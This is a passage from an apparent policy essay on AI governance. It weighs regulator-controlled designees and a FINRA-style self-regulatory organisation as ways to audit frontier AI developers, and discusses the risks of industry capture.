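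In this design, the regulator, not the developer, would choose and pay the specialists. The regulator would also have to exclude anyone who had recently worked for the developer, which could be difficult because so few organisations do this work.

Designees could also stay inside the developer but no longer be under its control. The regulator would select them, pay them from a levy on the industry and decide their promotions, and the company could not dismiss them or give them shares. This would remove much of the pressure that Boeing's unit members described, but designees who expected to return to an ordinary job at the company might still worry that a manager would hold an unwelcome finding against them.

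Designees would be most useful for narrow factual findings, such as whether the logs are complete or the monitoring covers every agent. Resident government inspectors could recheck a random sample of these findings. Whether a model is safe enough to release is a poor question to delegate, because there is no agreed standard for checking the answer.

A third design comes from finance, where self-regulatory organisations such as FINRA write and enforce rules under a government agency's supervision. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes such an organisation for AI. Industry money would let it pay market wages. Each developer would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors and could lend staff to the committees that write audit rules. Lawfare adds that the president could not remove members of its nonprofit board, which would give the organisation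 some protection from political pressure.

The proposal's response to the objection about capture is that every scheme faces it, and that a formal public process would be better than current lobbying. It would be better, but having developers lend staff to write the rules would give them more influence than they need. With only five firms, they could also coordinate easily. Congress could keep the industry funding and market wages, which help with recruitment, and leave the rules and the choice of directors to the supervising agency.
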